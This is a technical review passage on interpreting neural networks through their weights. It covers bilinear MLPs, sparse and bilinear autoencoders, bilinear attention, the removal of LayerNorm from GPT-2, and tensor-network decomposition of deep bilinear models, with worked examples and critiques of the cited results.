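In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue for the first possibility. They trained bilinear, SwiGLU, GELU-gated, ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks on tasks with a known mathematical structure. In the arithmetic tasks, each network received two numbers from 0 to 96 and had to add or multiply them modulo 97. The networks had one layer of 64 hidden units and represented each number with 32 dimensions. They trained on 90% of the 9,409 possible pairs.

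For each possible answer, Nema and colleagues made a 97 × 97 table of the network's score for that answer on every pair of inputs. They computed the bilinear network's tables directly from its weights, but had to run the other networks on every pair.

For addition, Nema and colleagues measured how many frequencies each table contains, using the entropy of its Fourier spectrum. If $n$ components are equally strong, the entropy is $\log n$. Their ideal is a table with a 1 for each pair that adds up to the answer and 0 elsewhere, which has 97 equal components and an entropy of 4.57.

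| Network | Fourier entropy | Equivalent number of equal components |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal table | 4.57 | 97 |
| Bilinear | about 3.5 | about 33 |
| ReLU and sigmoid | below 2.0 | fewer than 8 |

They conclude that the bilinear network learned the true structure of addition, while the ReLU network memorised a few frequencies. They found the same pattern modulo 113.

The ReLU network may instead have learned the simpler algorithm, judged by how many frequencies each network uses. A network only has to give the right answer the highest score, and a few frequencies are enough for that. The ReLU transformers that Yip and colleagues explained add numbers with a few frequencies, by an algorithm that works for all inputs. Each frequency accounts for two components, so the ReLU network here uses the equivalent of fewer than four frequencies and the bilinear network about 16. The bilinear network's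 figure may also reflect its size more than the demands of addition, because with 32 dimensions for each number, a clean spectrum of this kind can have at most 32 components.

The multiplication result has a similar problem, because the bilinear network's design limits the rank of its tables. Each table is a product of matrices that passes through the 32-dimensional representation, so its rank cannot exceed 32. The networks with activation functions have no such limit. About 25 dimensions captured 90% of the variation in the bilinear network's tables, which Nema and colleagues take as a sign that it found a compact solution. But the ideal table for any nonzero answer is not compact. It has a single 1 in each row and column except those for zero, so its rank is 96.

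The networks also received their inputs differently. The bilinear network multiplied a projection of the first number by a projection of the second, so its design already separated the two numbers and made them interact. The other networks received both numbers joined into one vector and had to learn to separate them and make them interact. A fair comparison would give the bilinear layer the joined vector too.

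The difference matters most in a third task, where the networks learned to give the next number on a cycle of 400. Nema and colleagues turned each network's output probabilities into a transition matrix and raised it to higher powers to predict several steps ahead. The bilinear network stayed accurate for about 80 steps, and the ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks for fewer than ten. But the bilinear network's second input, a label for the function it should compute, never changed because there was only one function. The network's scores were therefore a linear function of its representation of the number, so multiplication can't explain its success. The test also measures confidence more than correctness. If a network's top answer is always right, feeding each answer back in gives correct predictions for any number of steps, even if its probabilities are too spread out for the matrix predictions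 to stay accurate.

The strongest evidence for cleaner solutions comes from a task without these problems. The input has three parts, and the target is a product of the first and second parts plus a product of the second and third. Both networks received the whole input, and training penalised large weights. In the bilinear network, each active hidden unit specialised in one of the two products, while most ReLU units responded to all three parts. Removing units from the bilinear network could eliminate nearly all of the first product while keeping over 90% of the network's performance on the second. Removing units from the ReLU network lowered performance on both products together.

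Nema and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for this separation. If training starts from small weights that line up with the components of the target matrix, each component grows independently of the others. Real training doesn't guarantee that alignment. The target was also a sum of products, which a bilinear layer can represent exactly and a ReLU layer can only approximate. The experiment therefore shows that bilinear networks learn separable solutions to problems made of products. Nema and colleagues say this result may not carry over to less structured data, such as natural images.

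## Finding circuits in language models with bilinear layers

To find circuits in a language model, Pearce and colleagues train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the inputs and outputs of a bilinear MLP layer. The SAEs supply the features, and the layer's weights give the strength of every connection between them.

### From features to interactions

For one MLP layer, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train one SAE on the vectors that enter the layer and another on the vectors that leave it.
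2. Choose an output feature. Its encoder vector $e$ determines what activates it, so use $e$ as the output direction and compute the interaction matrix $Q$.
3. For every pair of input features, with directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, compute the coefficient $d_i^T Q\, d_j$.
4. Rank the pairs by the size of their coefficients.

If input feature $i$ is active at strength $a_i$, the output feature receives

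$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j\; d_i^T Q\, d_j$$

For example, suppose two input features are active at strengths 2 and 3. Their coefficient as a pair is 0.1, and their coefficients with themselves are 0.01 and −0.02. The pair appears twice in the sum, once in each order, so it contributes 2 × 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 1.2. The first feature alone adds 0.01 × 2² = 0.04 and the second adds −0.02 × 3² = −0.18, so the output feature receives 1.2 + 0.04 − 0.18 = 1.06.

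In the six-layer model trained on children's stories, the SAEs had 2,048 features and kept only the 30 largest activations at each position (TopK). Each output feature therefore has about 2.1 million coefficients, one for each pair of input features, including each feature paired with itself, but at most 465 of them contribute at any one position.

The coefficients come from the weights, so they are the same for every input. The sum is still approximate because the active features never add up exactly to the vector that entered the layer. The eigenvectors of $Q$ avoid this error because they are applied to the vector itself, and they require only the output SAE.

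### The negation circuit

Pearce and colleagues illustrate the method with two output features in layer 4. Both activate on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next, and the other makes negative words such as "bad" and "sad" more likely. Pearce and colleagues call these features not-good and not-bad, after the phrases they help to complete. The two write to the residual stream in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

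The strongest interactions behind the not-good feature are between input features that make negative words more likely and input features that respond to negations. Pairs with one feature from each group have large positive coefficients, but the coefficient of each feature with itself is negligible. So the not-good feature needs both a negative mood and a negation to activate. In a story where something sad has happened, "the boy was" might be followed by "sad", but "the boy was not" is more likely to be followed by "happy".

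(A later passage in the paper calls the first group positive. This must be a slip, because the figure gives the circuit's only positive-sentiment feature a different symbol, and that feature's interactions have the opposite sign.)

The interaction matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66, much like the worked example of a logical AND. To see how they produce the circuit, suppose that the negative-sentiment and negation features each have a dot product of 0.5 with the eigenvector for 0.62, and dot products of 0.5 and −0.5, respectively, with the eigenvector for −0.66. Suppose also that the positive-sentiment feature points the opposite way from the negative-sentiment one. These dot products are invented for illustration, but the eigenvalues are the actual ones.

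| Active features | From eigenvalue 0.62 | From eigenvalue −0.66 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 0.155 | −0.165 | −0.01 |
| Negation | 0.155 | −0.165 | −0.01 |
| Negative sentiment and negation | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Positive sentiment and negation | 0 | −0.66 | −0.66 |

Either feature alone produces almost nothing because the two contributions cancel. The last row suggests how the not-bad feature could arise from the same computation. If its encoder vector is also nearly opposite to the not-good feature's, its interaction matrix has nearly the same entries with the signs reversed, and the −0.66 becomes a strong activation.

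Pearce and colleagues also checked the eigenvectors against directions that don't come from an SAE. The difference between the unembedding vectors of "bad" and "good" lined up with the sentiment features, and the layer's input for the word "not" at the start of a text lined up with the negation features.

Values computed from the two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the not-good feature's activation across inputs, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.

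Grouping features by eigenvector may also help with feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features. In a web summary of the work, Pearce and colleagues say eigenvectors partly resolve this problem by finding what the features have in common. Here, a single pair of eigenvectors covers a group of sentiment features that a list of feature pairs would show separately.

Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that this example is cherry-picked. It also covers only one layer. Information about the story's mood must have reached the word "not" from earlier words, and the circuit does not explain how attention moved it there. Pearce and colleagues support the circuit with weights and correlations, but do not test how removing it changes the model's predictions. They expect a similar circuit would be harder to find in a conventional MLP, but do not look for one.

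### How many eigenvectors a feature needs

Pearce and colleagues also tested more broadly whether a few eigenvectors are enough to approximate most output features. They used a layer about two thirds of the way through the children's-story model and each of the two bilinear models trained on web text, which have 162 and 335 million parameters. For every output feature, they kept only the top eigenvectors and measured how well the resulting values correlated with the feature's true activation, using only inputs where the feature was active.

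With a single eigenvector, the average correlation was about 0.65. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. Nine features drawn at random from the largest model ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, and seven of them were above 0.75. The not-good feature, at 0.76 with two eigenvectors, is fairly ordinary by this measure. The paper uses it as an example because its computation is easy to describe.

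An arbitrary output direction would probably need far more eigenvectors, since it combines thousands of hidden units and each unit can add two eigenvalues. A few eigenvectors work well for SAE features, which suggests that these features correspond to something the layer computes simply.

How well a few eigenvectors approximate an SAE's features depends heavily on how long the SAE has trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five larger SAEs on the same layer of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors.

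| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The usual measures of an SAE's quality barely changed, while the correlation more than tripled. The language model's weights stayed the same, so all the change came from the directions the SAEs learned. In the SAEs with little training, the features fell into a group with high correlations and a group with low ones, and longer training moved features into the high group. Pearce and colleagues take this as a sign of convergence, but the average was still rising at the end of the longest run. Anyone who measures low correlations in another model would need to rule out an undertrained SAE before concluding that the layer's computation is complicated.

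### What the correlations leave out

A correlation of 0.75 means that a straight-line fit to the approximation accounts for 56% of the variance in the feature's activation. Correlation ignores scale and offset, so the approximation's own error can be larger than the error of the fit. If the true activations are 1, 2 and 3 and the eigenvectors give 12, 14 and 16, the correlation is still 1.

Measuring the correlation only on active inputs also hides cases where the approximation predicts activity but the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature has activations of 2, 3 and 4 on three inputs and is inactive on three others, while the approximation gives 2, 3 and 4 on both sets. The correlation is 1 on the active inputs but 0.25 over all six. Pearce and colleagues restrict the test because weak activations dominate the full set of inputs and lower the correlation, and large activations probably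 matter more. But an explanation of a feature should also account for when it stays inactive. The not-good feature's correlation of 0.66 over all inputs offers some reassurance on this point.

Although the researchers removed the activation function from the MLP, the SAEs they use to describe it still have one. The paper's formula ends with a ReLU, but the SAEs use TopK, so whether a feature is active depends on the values of other features as well as its own interaction matrix. A feature with a value of 2, for example, is active only if fewer than 30 others exceed it.

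We can bound the approximation error from the weights alone. If every omitted eigenvalue has absolute value at most $\mu$, the approximation to $x^T Q x$ is wrong by at most $\mu \lVert x \rVert^2$ for every input $x$. Pearce and colleagues suggest that bounds based on the omitted weights could support safety guarantees, although they did not compute any. When many small eigenvalues are left out, such a bound may be far larger than the typical error.

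### How much still depends on data

The method's explanations are only partly weight-based, because the SAEs learned their features from about 150 million tokens of text. If that text had contained few negations, the SAE might not have learned a "not good" feature for the method to explain.

The method still depends less on data than a transcoder, which learns the connection between input and output from a sample and can therefore learn a false one. In this method, the sample only determines which directions to analyze. A badly chosen direction may have a complicated interaction matrix or no clear meaning, but the matrix describes exactly how the layer computes that direction's value, even on inputs unlike the sample.

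The dictionary can also miss part of what the layer does. The table above reports "loss recovered", which usually means the share of the layer's benefit to the model that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's real output. The SAE with the most training recovered only 66%, so even a perfect explanation of all its features would leave a considerable part of the layer's effect unexplained.

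### Dictionaries without an activation function

Researchers have since tried removing the activation function from the dictionary as well. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replace each SAE feature with a product of two readings:

$$f_j = (l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x)$$

Each unit of the bilinear autoencoder, called a latent, has an interaction matrix. A weighted sum of latents therefore has one too, and a researcher can find its eigenvectors without running any text through the model. While an ordinary SAE reconstructs the vector $x$, the bilinear autoencoder reconstructs the matrix $xx^T$, which holds the product of every pair of entries in $x$. Its reconstruction is the sum of $f_j\, l_j r_j^T$ over all latents.

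For a model with 1,024 dimensions, $xx^T$ has about a million entries, but training never has to write them out. The squared reconstruction error expands to

$$\sum_i \sum_j f_i f_j\,(l_i \cdot l_j)(r_i \cdot r_j) \;-\; 2\sum_j f_j^2 \;+\; \lVert x \rVert^4$$

which needs only the latents' values, the length of $x$ and the dot products between the latents' own vectors.

Without a cutoff, nearly every latent has some nonzero value on every input, so the training needs another way to encourage sparsity. Dooms and Gauderis penalise a latent's density, which they compute from its values $f$ on a batch of $n$ inputs:

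$$\frac{\lVert f \rVert_1 / \lVert f \rVert_2 - 1}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Here $\lVert f \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\lVert f \rVert_2$ is the length of the vector. For a latent measured on four inputs, the values (4, 0, 0, 0) give a density of 0, (3, 1, 0, 0) about 0.26, and (2, 2, 2, 2) a density of 1. Halving all the values leaves the density unchanged, so training can't reduce the penalty by shrinking a latent towards zero, which is a common problem with other penalties.

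### Curved sets of activations

The main attraction of quadratic latents is that they can describe shapes that a single direction cannot. Some concepts appear to occupy a curve or surface in activation space, which researchers call a manifold. A circle in two dimensions is the simplest case:

| Point on the circle | SAE feature, ReLU(x₁) | Quadratic latent, x₁² + x₂² |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
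| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

An SAE needs several features to cover the circle, each responding to one arc, and a researcher then has to notice that they belong together. The quadratic latent has the same value everywhere on the circle. It combines two squares, so finding such shapes requires an autoencoder that groups its products.

Dooms and Gauderis trained an autoencoder on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with SwiGLU layers. They forced its 16,384 latents through a narrower layer, which encouraged latents that vary together to share a dimension. They then combined groups of ten related latents, took the three most important eigenvectors of each combination, and plotted the model's activations along them. The first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, and different uses of "new" formed a triangle.

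These plots were the most interesting of about 50 that they inspected. Most concepts looked mainly linear, but roughly half of the plots showed some nonlinear structure. They also show the first four latents as an unselected sample, and one of these responded both to words like "global" and to words like "believe". They suspect that the two groups of words share a subspace but have no deeper connection, so a latent of this kind can have several meanings, like an SAE feature.

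### Three kinds of latent

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, build the grouping into the dictionary. They compare three versions with 8,192 latents each, mainly on Qwen3.5-0.8B:

- Atomic latents are single products.
- Composite latents combine a few products from a shared pool of 16,384. Only 0.1% of the possible combinations are allowed, or about 16 products per latent on average.
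- Quadratic latents can combine any number of products from the pool.

Quadratic latents had the lowest reconstruction error in every layer tested, followed by composite latents and then atomic latents. The study found similar results on Gemma-3-1B. On Llama-3.2-1B, which has twice as many dimensions as the Qwen model, both the bilinear autoencoders and an ordinary SAE of the same size did much worse.

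In most layers and versions, the bilinear autoencoders also had lower error than an SAE with 32 active features, but a fair comparison is difficult. The SAE was trained to reconstruct $x$ but scored on $xx^T$. Dooms and colleagues convert the error exactly, which roughly doubles small errors, but an SAE trained to reconstruct $xx^T$ might have done better. The SAE could also use only 32 features at each position, while a bilinear autoencoder can use small values from thousands of latents. In the earlier paper, Dooms and Gauderis limited a bilinear autoencoder to its largest activations and needed more than 500 to match the reconstruction of the versions without a cutoff.

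The 2026 paper also uses a theorem to claim a different kind of sparsity, that squared latents are active less often than linear ones. A squared latent is active when $(w \cdot x)^2 > \tau$, and a linear one when $w \cdot x > \tau$. For random inputs of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions and $\tau = 0.5$, the squared latent is active about $10^{-56}$ times as often. This is entirely because the squared latent needs a dot product of size above 0.71, while the linear one needs only 0.5. If both need a dot product of size 0.5, the squared latent is active twice as often, because it also responds to $-x$.

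At layer 18, five dimensions captured most of the structure of most composite latents, while quadratic latents consistently needed many more. The low dimension of the composite latents therefore comes partly from the limit on how many products each may combine, and Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that such structure doesn't emerge unless the training requires it.

Some of the shapes have a plausible meaning. One latent places uses of "drug" among common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol, and another separates uses of "in" by whether a time or a place comes next. The authors sampled six latents by index, skipping two that were active too often to be interesting. Two of the six were mainly linear, and the other four showed clusters.

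### Stable as a whole, unstable in detail

Dooms and colleagues can compare two autoencoders exactly from their weights. When they varied only the sparsity penalty, the best match between individual latents was 15 to 50%, but the autoencoders as a whole were over 90% similar at comparable levels of sparsity.

This is possible because two autoencoders can hold the same information in different combinations. For example, one might learn the latents $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, and the other

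$$\frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2}{\sqrt2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{x_1^2 - x_2^2}{\sqrt2}$$

On the input (3, 1), the first pair has the values 9 and 1, and the second pair has 10/√2 and 8/√2. The second decoder divides the sum of its two values by √2 to recover the 9, and their difference by √2 to recover the 1. The two autoencoders share no latents but give the same reconstruction. Dooms and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry less about which decomposition is true and more about which is easiest to interpret. For someone tracing a circuit, the lack of a unique decomposition means that a connection between two particular latents may not exist in the next training run, even if the subspace they belong to does.

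Reconstructing products also discards the overall sign of the activation vector, since $x$ and $-x$ have the same products. That could matter for circuits like the negation circuit, where the not-good and not-bad features point in nearly opposite directions. A latent that squares the activation's projection onto its direction would respond almost equally to both.

Neither paper includes a causal ablation. Both leave it to future work to change or remove the structures they found and measure the effect on the model's output. The activations for years form a circle, but later layers might use only one direction of it, or none.

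Bilinear autoencoders also learn from activations, so they remove the activation function from the dictionary but still depend on data. Dooms and Gauderis have not yet used them to trace a bilinear layer, but they propose linking the latents of successive layers to follow how features combine through a deep network. This is possible in principle because a quadratic latent of a bilinear layer's output is a polynomial of degree 4 in the layer's input, with coefficients that come from the weights.

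## Extending the method to attention, normalisation and many layers

A transformer whose MLPs are all bilinear is still not a polynomial, because of the softmax in attention and the division in normalisation. A researcher can freeze both at their values for one input, as Elhage and colleagues did with attention patterns, but the explanation then covers only that input. Replacing both with sums and products gives a multilinear model, whose output is a polynomial in its input. The polynomial's degree grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the complete formula soon becomes too long to write down.

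### Attention as a product

Softmax divides the exponential of each attention score by the sum of the exponentials at all the positions a head can attend to. The exponential isn't a polynomial, and the sum makes each position's share of the attention depend on the scores of all the others. If there are two positions, both with a score of 2, each receives half the attention. Adding a third position with the same score reduces each share to a third, although the first two scores haven't changed.

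Bilinear attention, which Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use in their transformers, computes two scores for each pair of positions and multiplies them:

$$A_{ij} = (x_i^T Q_1^T K_1 x_j)\,(x_i^T Q_2^T K_2 x_j)$$

A simpler version squares a single score. Two sets of query and key matrices make the layer more expressive, just as a bilinear MLP is more expressive than a squared one of the same width.

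The head then sums $A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$ over the positions $j$. Each term contains $x_i$ twice and $x_j$ three times, so the output is a polynomial of degree 5 in the residual stream, whose coefficients come from the weights.

Suppose the two scores are 2 and 3 for one earlier position and −1 and −2 for another. The pattern values are their products, 6 and 2. Two negative scores therefore give a positive value, just as two negative readings do in a bilinear hidden unit. If the scores were 2 and −3, the value would be −6, and the head would subtract what it reads at that position. Unlike softmax weights, pattern values can be negative and don't have to sum to 1.

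### Rank and cost

The product of two scores is also a single dot product between longer vectors. If $q$ and $k$ are the first query and key, and $r$ and $s$ the second, then

$$(q \cdot k)(r \cdot s) = \sum_a \sum_b (q_a r_b)(k_a s_b)$$

For example, let $q = (1, 2)$, $k = (3, 1)$, $r = (1, -1)$ and $s = (2, 1)$. The scores $q \cdot k = 5$ and $r \cdot s = 1$ have product 5. The longer vectors $q \otimes r = (1, -1, 2, -2)$ and $k \otimes s = (6, 3, 2, 1)$ also have dot product 5.

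With a head dimension of $d_h$, the longer vectors have $d_h^2$ entries, so the matrix of pattern values has rank at most $d_h^2$, which is 16,384 for the common head dimension of 128. A softmax pattern can have full rank at any length, which makes it more expressive on very long texts. The $d_h^2$ limit applies before the causal mask, which stops positions from attending to later ones. Masking can raise the rank. For example, a matrix of ones has rank 1, but setting everything above its diagonal to zero gives it full rank.

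The same rewriting can reduce computation. Ordinary attention compares every pair of positions, which takes about $n^2 d_h$ multiplications for $n$ positions. With the longer vectors, a head can keep and reuse a running total of the products of keys and values as it moves through the text, which takes about $n d_h^3$ multiplications. This is fewer when $n$ exceeds $d_h^2$, or about 16,000 tokens for a head dimension of 128. (The write-up that makes this comparison mistakenly gives 1,600, but its own formula gives the larger number.) At a million tokens, ordinary attention takes about sixty times as many multiplications.

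In the informal runs with 500-million-parameter models mentioned earlier, the version with both bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches of web text to reach a loss of 3.0. It also had about 10% more parameters because of the additional query and key matrices, so the comparison slightly favours it. The experimenter tried a baseline that also had doubled matrices, but it did much worse than its published results, possibly because of a bug. The batch count also leaves out running speed, and softmax attention ran faster with its highly optimised GPU code.

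Results were much worse near the size of GPT-2 Small, but the experimenter's personal estimate, based on a handful of runs, is that true performance is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. The models also normalised their queries and keys, so they weren't strictly polynomials.

### What a shared denominator does to a trace

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) rescales the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer, and again before the unembedding:

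$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Researchers can fold everything except the division by $\sigma$ into neighbouring weight matrices. RMSNorm, a common alternative, does not subtract the mean but keeps the division.

Suppose the stream is the sum of two components, $a = (3, 0)$ and $b = (0, 4)$, and normalisation divides the sum by its length, 5. The result is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and a trace with the denominator frozen attributes $(0.6, 0)$ to $a$. But if we remove $a$, the length falls to 4 and the result is $(0, 1)$, so the actual effect of $a$ was $(0.6, -0.2)$. It lowered the second entry of the result even though its own second entry is 0. In a transformer, every component that changes the length of the stream affects almost every later component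 in this way.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They computed each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the final denominator frozen, then compared it with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output and recomputed the denominator. The average difference was 49% of the average effect, with a 95% interval from 30 to 66%.

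The problem is less severe for bilinear layers without biases, because rescaling their input leaves the direction of their output unchanged. A researcher can still read the relative sizes of the interactions from the weights, and only one number per position is missing. That number matters once the layer adds its output to the residual stream, because it determines how large the output is relative to the vector already there.

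Small multilinear models can avoid dividing each vector by its own size. During training, their developers divide by an average over a batch of examples instead. After training, this average is a constant, so it can be folded into the next matrix. Deep models probably need the per-vector division, but researchers could train them with normalisation and then remove it.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

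Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed the normalisation from GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation of the stream varies little between tokens, except at the first token and the marker between documents, so a constant can replace it. Making this replacement throughout the model at once damaged it irreparably. Heimersheim instead removed the normalisation one layer at a time and fine-tuned the model between removals, starting with the MLPs, then the queries and keys, then the values, and finally the unembedding. The first token and the document marker had separate constants until the end.

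The best run used about 590 million tokens. On web text, its loss was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same fine-tuning but kept its normalisation. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a 0.05 increase in loss is comparable to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

Baroni and colleagues extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a penalty for differences in the stream's standard deviation between positions. The table gives the rise in loss compared with the better of two models that kept LayerNorm, the original and one with equivalent fine-tuning.

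| Model | OpenWebText | The Pile, filtered | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.067 | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.025 | 0.096 | 0.142 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.218 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 0.025 | 127.8 |

Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 XL's average loss on The Pile reached 130 because a very small number of samples had enormous losses. Its median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01 with LayerNorm. The filtered version excludes sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning text, such as certain control characters. Normalisation may therefore matter little on familiar text but prevent very large losses on unfamiliar inputs. This is a concern for weight-based analysis, which is supposed to be most useful on inputs that nobody sampled.

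Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap on ordinary text. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a smoother procedure that fades out all the internal normalisation layers together. It reaches losses in the same range for all four sizes but keeps the final LayerNorm. This is only a modest drawback for tracing, because the final division multiplies all the logits at a position by the same positive number. Apart from a bias term, it therefore affects the model's confidence but not its ranking of tokens.

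Removing LayerNorm makes some but not all interpretability methods more accurate. The 49% error in Baroni and colleagues' test necessarily fell to zero, because there was no longer a denominator. Attribution patching did not improve significantly, although researchers had often blamed LayerNorm for its errors. This makes it less likely that RelP's treatment of normalisation explains most of its improvement over ordinary gradients, though the two studies tested different things.

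Removing LayerNorm does little harm, which Heimersheim took as evidence that freezing the denominator probably hides little of importance. The 49% error is a reason for more caution, because a model may be able to learn to work without an operation that still shapes the original's behaviour. Baroni and colleagues also found that certain neurons, thought to regulate GPT-2's confidence through LayerNorm, are inactive in the modified models. An explanation of a modified model therefore may not apply to the original. The modified models also keep softmax attention and GELU, so they aren't polynomials either.

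### How the degree grows

Each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so $L$ layers give degree $2^L$. If one layer computes $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_3$ and the next multiplies them, the output is $x_1x_2^2x_3$, which has degree 4. The table describes a stack of bilinear layers with 512 dimensions and 2,048 hidden units, without biases or skip connections.

| Layers | Degree | Possible terms in each output | Stored weights |
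|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 131,328 | 3.1 million |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 billion | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 8 | about 10¹⁷ | 9.4 million |
| 12 | 4,096 | about 10⁶⁹⁵ | 37.7 million |

Bilinear attention makes the degree grow faster. An attention layer of degree 5 followed by a bilinear MLP multiplies the degree by 10, so twelve such pairs reach a degree of a trillion. The number of stored weights still grows only in proportion to the number of layers, so nearly all of the possible coefficients depend on one another.

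Skip connections and biases add lower-degree terms, and most high-degree terms may have tiny coefficients. But nobody can list the terms to find out which ones matter.

### Redwood's attempt to expand a model by order

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, encountered this problem in 2022. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe Greenblatt's unpublished attempt to explain how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked this behaviour because it accounts for a relatively large part of such a model's loss, whereas many interpretability researchers pick behaviours that look easy to explain.

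Greenblatt rewrote the model as a sum of terms of increasing order. First-order terms show how single words affect the prediction, second-order terms adjust for pairs of words, and so on. By the fifth order, the expressions were so large that they were hard to compute efficiently. He made more progress with polynomial language models, which made some of the decompositions easier, but the number of terms still grew.

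The terms Greenblatt could compute were also hard to interpret. The models used many small heuristics. In one case, a model attended slightly more to a word if it was capitalised, and another effect partly cancelled this. He found no clear way to write all of this down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model. He now thinks this kind of expansion is probably the wrong strategy.

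This is a recollection of unpublished work, so nobody else can check the details. It still raises two objections to multilinear models, that they have too many terms to compute and that the terms may be too messy to understand even if computed. The answer to the first is that a researcher never has to expand the polynomial.

### Working with the network unexpanded

For a power of a dot product, we can find the exact sum of the tensor's squared entries without computing any of the entries. If $w = (1, 2)$, the tensor for $(w \cdot x)^2$ has entries 1, 2, 2 and 4. Their squares add up to 25, which equals $(w \cdot w)^2$. The tensor for $(w \cdot x)^{4096}$ has $2^{4096}$ entries, but the sum of their squares is $(w \cdot w)^{4096} = 5^{4096}$, which we can find from one dot product.

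A tensor network extends this idea to whole models. It represents a large tensor as small tensors joined along shared indices, just as a product of two thin matrices can represent a large matrix. In a stack of $L$ bilinear layers, the small tensors are the layers' own bilinear tensors. Drawn in full, the network is a tree with the output at the root and $2^L$ copies of the input at the leaves, because each layer takes two copies of the layer below. The copies of a layer are identical, so a calculation that moves through the tree only has to process each layer once.

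Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, use this structure to find the important directions at every layer of a deep model. They call their models χ-nets. A χ-net is a stack of bilinear layers between an embedding and an unembedding, with a constant 1 added to the input so that the polynomial can include terms of lower degree. They symmetrise each layer's tensor, then apply an algorithm called ODT, for orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation:

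1. **Orthogonalise, from the input up.** Flatten a layer's tensor into a matrix with one row for each output, and factor this into $RQ$, where the rows of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1. Keep $Q$ as the new layer and multiply $R$ into both inputs of the next layer. The model's output stays the same. After the last layer, all the remaining differences in scale are in the unembedding, $U$.
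2. **Rank the hidden directions, from the output down.** Start with $G = U^T U$ and pass it down through each layer. If $f$ is the layer's tensor and $G'$ the matrix from above, the matrix for the layer's input is

$$G_{ab} = \sum_{k,l,c} f_{kac}\, G'_{kl}\, f_{lbc}$$

The eigenvectors of $G$ are the hidden directions, and each eigenvalue gives the part of the whole tensor's squared size that depends on that direction.

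3. **Truncate.** Keep the directions with the largest eigenvalues and fold them into the neighbouring layers, which makes the model narrower.

The order of the first two steps matters because a hidden unit can be large without affecting the output much. Suppose a layer computes $y_1 = 10x_1^2$ and $y_2 = x_2^2$, and the next layer outputs $0.001y_1^2 + y_2^2$. When $x_1 = x_2$, $y_1$ seems ten times as important as $y_2$ if we look only at the first layer, but it contributes only a tenth as much to the output.

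Orthogonalising rescales the hidden units to $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ and moves the factor of 10 into the second layer. That layer now computes $0.1y_1^2 + y_2^2$, so its interaction matrix has 0.1 and 1 on the diagonal, and $G$ has their squares, 0.01 and 1. The first hidden unit is much less important than the second, and removing it loses only about 1% of the tensor's squared size.

Dooms and colleagues also bound the error from truncation. In an $L$-layer model, the relative error stays below $\varepsilon$ if each layer loses less than a fraction $\varepsilon^2/(2^{L+1}-1)$ of the squared size. The printed condition uses the squares of the eigenvalues of $G$ to measure this loss, which seems to be a slip, since the squared error depends on the eigenvalues themselves. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1, dropping the smaller one loses 9% of the squared size, but the printed formula gives 1%. Even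 the corrected condition becomes strict in deep models, because the denominator grows from 15 for three layers to 8,191 for twelve.

### A three-layer image classifier

Dooms and colleagues tested ODT on a three-layer model trained to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. The model is 256 dimensions wide and about 85% accurate. They could remove about 70% of its dimensions without reducing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop.

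They also compared ODT with an ordinary singular value decomposition (SVD) of each layer by itself. The table gives the effective number of dimensions, which is low when a few directions account for most of the size.

| Position in the model | SVD of single layers | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Input to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Input to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Input to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
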